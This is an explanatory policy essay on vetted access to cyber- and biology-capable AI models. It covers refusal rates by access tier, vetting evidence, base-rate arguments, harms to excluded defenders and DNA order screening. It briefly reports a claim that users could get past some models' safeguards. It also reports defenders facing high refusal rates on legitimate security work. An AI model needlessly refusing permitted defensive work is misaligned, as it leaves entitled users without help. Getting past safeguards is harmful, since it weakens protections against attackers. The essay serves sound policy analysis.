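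OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) gives figures that show how much difference an access tier can make. It describes two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue users get the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate software that screens hacking requests. Red users can also get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often. OpenAI measured how often each set-up completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

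| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue access | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red access | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red access | 95.0% |

Removing the screening software made almost no difference on requests of this kind, because the model itself still refused. The test did not measure routine defensive work, where Blue users may gain much more. The figures also show whether the model would help, not how well it could. On one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than the ordinary model.

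Vetting can fail if someone steals an approved user's account, so the programmes have strict security rules. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will ban long-lasting keys even in its lowest tier from 15 December 2026. Both companies also monitor use. These measures seem sensible given the key thefts Anthropic has recorded.

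These programmes are company policies that can change at any time, though governments can still intervene. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the US placed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026, at least partly because of a claim that users could get past their safeguards. By October, Anthropic was offering newer Mythos models to vetted customers.

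### Skill or intent?

The programmes ask applicants for different kinds of evidence, as the table shows.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, a description of the security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of skill or professional standing, background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, review with the US government |
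| OpenAI, Daybreak | Individuals and organisations | Identity, legal promises about use |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, a purpose that fits the institution's mission |

Anthropic's Red Team tier is for people who test systems by attacking them with permission. Depending on the type of organisation, applicants may need professional certificates, published research or a record of finding flaws. In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the system has approved each test in advance.

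Certificates show that a person can do the work, but they are little direct evidence of whether the person will do it lawfully. If most attackers lack expertise, selecting users by skill gives the strongest model to the people who could do the most damage with it. Prior authorisation is better evidence of intent because it concerns a particular use.

Skill may still have been a useful indirect test of trustworthiness. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that doctors and engineers rarely use their knowledge to kill because their long professional training also teaches ethics. A person who gets the ability from a model skips that training. On this view, requiring credentials for access restores some of the protection that training provided.

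Vetting is imperfect protection, as Aum Shinrikyo's trained members showed. Many of the working scientists in Anthropic's biology cases could presumably prove their identity and affiliation and show that their research fitted their institution's purpose.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires participating organisations to have ways to report misconduct and controls on insiders, such as background checks where appropriate. They must also name somebody to watch for insider threats and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. The organisation therefore does part of the checking, which works only if the organisation is trustworthy. Checks on employees offer little protection if a state runs the laboratory and wants the harmful result.

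Vetting can reduce risk even if it reveals nothing about intent, because fewer people have access. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a serious attack. A model with 100 million users would have about 100 such people among them, while one with 10,000 vetted users would have 0.01 on average. For the vetted group to produce as many successful attacks, each attacker in it would have to be 10,000 times as likely to succeed, which is impossible if attackers in the larger group have more than a one in 10,000 chance of success.

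This calculation assumes that attackers are spread evenly among applicants, but a determined group may seek out access. For example, one of the North Korean workers with false identities could be employed by an approved organisation. Checks on employees and limits on the number of users therefore matter more than they would if every attacker acted alone.

In biology, vetted access may also withhold less than it appears to. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model that the company offers only to eligible organisations. In the tests OpenAI reported, the model's clearest improvement over an ordinary model was in choosing materials for molecular cloning, the kind of decision many novices in the Active Site trial failed at. But other models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that misled those novices. A novice without access to GPT-Rosalind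 may therefore get much of the same advice from those models, if their safeguards allow it.

### What defenders without access lose

A large security company can get credentials more easily than a hospital or a lone researcher. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, which covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. They need a government identity document and may have to take a photograph of themselves. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Even skilled individuals cannot apply for the tiers that allow exploit development. A small testing firm can apply for those tiers, but if it lacks stronger credentials, it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work.

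Legitimate users outside a vetted-access programme face the same refusals as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Strict safeguards can hinder defenders more than attackers, because an attacker who is refused can switch to an open model or an illegal reseller, while a company that follows the law may have fewer alternatives.

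Aspen Digital adds that if developers choose members case by case, whole parts of a country's critical infrastructure may remain exposed. If the criteria are unclear, organisations cannot tell whether a developer rejected them because of risk or because they lacked the right relationships. Selective access can also give the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors.

Access alone would not solve the problem for many excluded organisations. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that hospitals, water companies and ports often lack the staff to use a powerful model safely. A software repair can disrupt a hospital's equipment, so someone has to test it first, and a free token budget does not provide the skill to do that. They want governments to help turn models into tools suited to such organisations and to pay for engineers who can install them.

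OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to subsidise access. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, including training, technical support and cheaper model use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a scanning product that lets business customers run Mythos 5 on their own code, and $35 million in credits for open-source security.

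Anthropic can approve outside companies to build defensive tools in which the customer neither directs the model nor sees its raw output. These tools could spread the model's benefits with less risk. A water company, for example, could receive a list of security problems and suggested repairs without getting a general-purpose hacking agent. The specialists who built the tool would supply much of the skill, as with a good scaffold.

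Vetted access can only delay the spread of a capability. Ee and Kraprayoon compare it to a quarantine, which helps if people use the time to develop a vaccine. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic likewise expects cheap models with powerful hacking abilities to arrive soon. If open models catch up in eight months and a hospital takes a year to patch a flaw, the hospital will be exposed for four months despite the discoverers' head start. Faster patching would help that hospital more than a slightly longer restriction on the model.

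### Checking DNA orders

Some biological projects require DNA that a specialist company makes to order. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, check that the customer has a legitimate need, and refuse the order if either check raises a concern. These checks apply equally to a rich novice and a poor expert, because neither model use nor expertise can produce the DNA by itself. They also apply whether the customer's plan came from a frontier model, an open model or a textbook.

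In the earlier example of ten capable groups and 10,000 individuals, the better model would lead to 13 successes on average, three by groups and ten by individuals. A spending limit that stopped nine-tenths of the individuals but none of the groups would reduce the total to four. If every project needed a DNA order, and screening permanently stopped nine-tenths of both the groups and the individuals, the total would fall to 1.3. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how many real attackers either measure would stop.

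Screening by one supplier offers little protection if others do no checks, and a list of known threats may not cover a new one. Some biological threats do not require made-to-order DNA. Screening is also weaker against a state that can make its own materials, so it is most useful against individuals and groups that depend on commercial suppliers.

Screening rules are still incomplete. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not require every supplier to do so. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the framework. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory checks on sales of risky biotechnology products.

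Hacking doesn't require an equivalent purchase that could be screened, since an attacker can do everything with a computer and a network connection. The closest substitute is protecting the target. Fixing a flaw stops everyone who relies on it, whether they found it with $20,000 of model use or years of experience. Stronger passwords and login checks would have blocked the attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls, no matter which AI tools they could afford.
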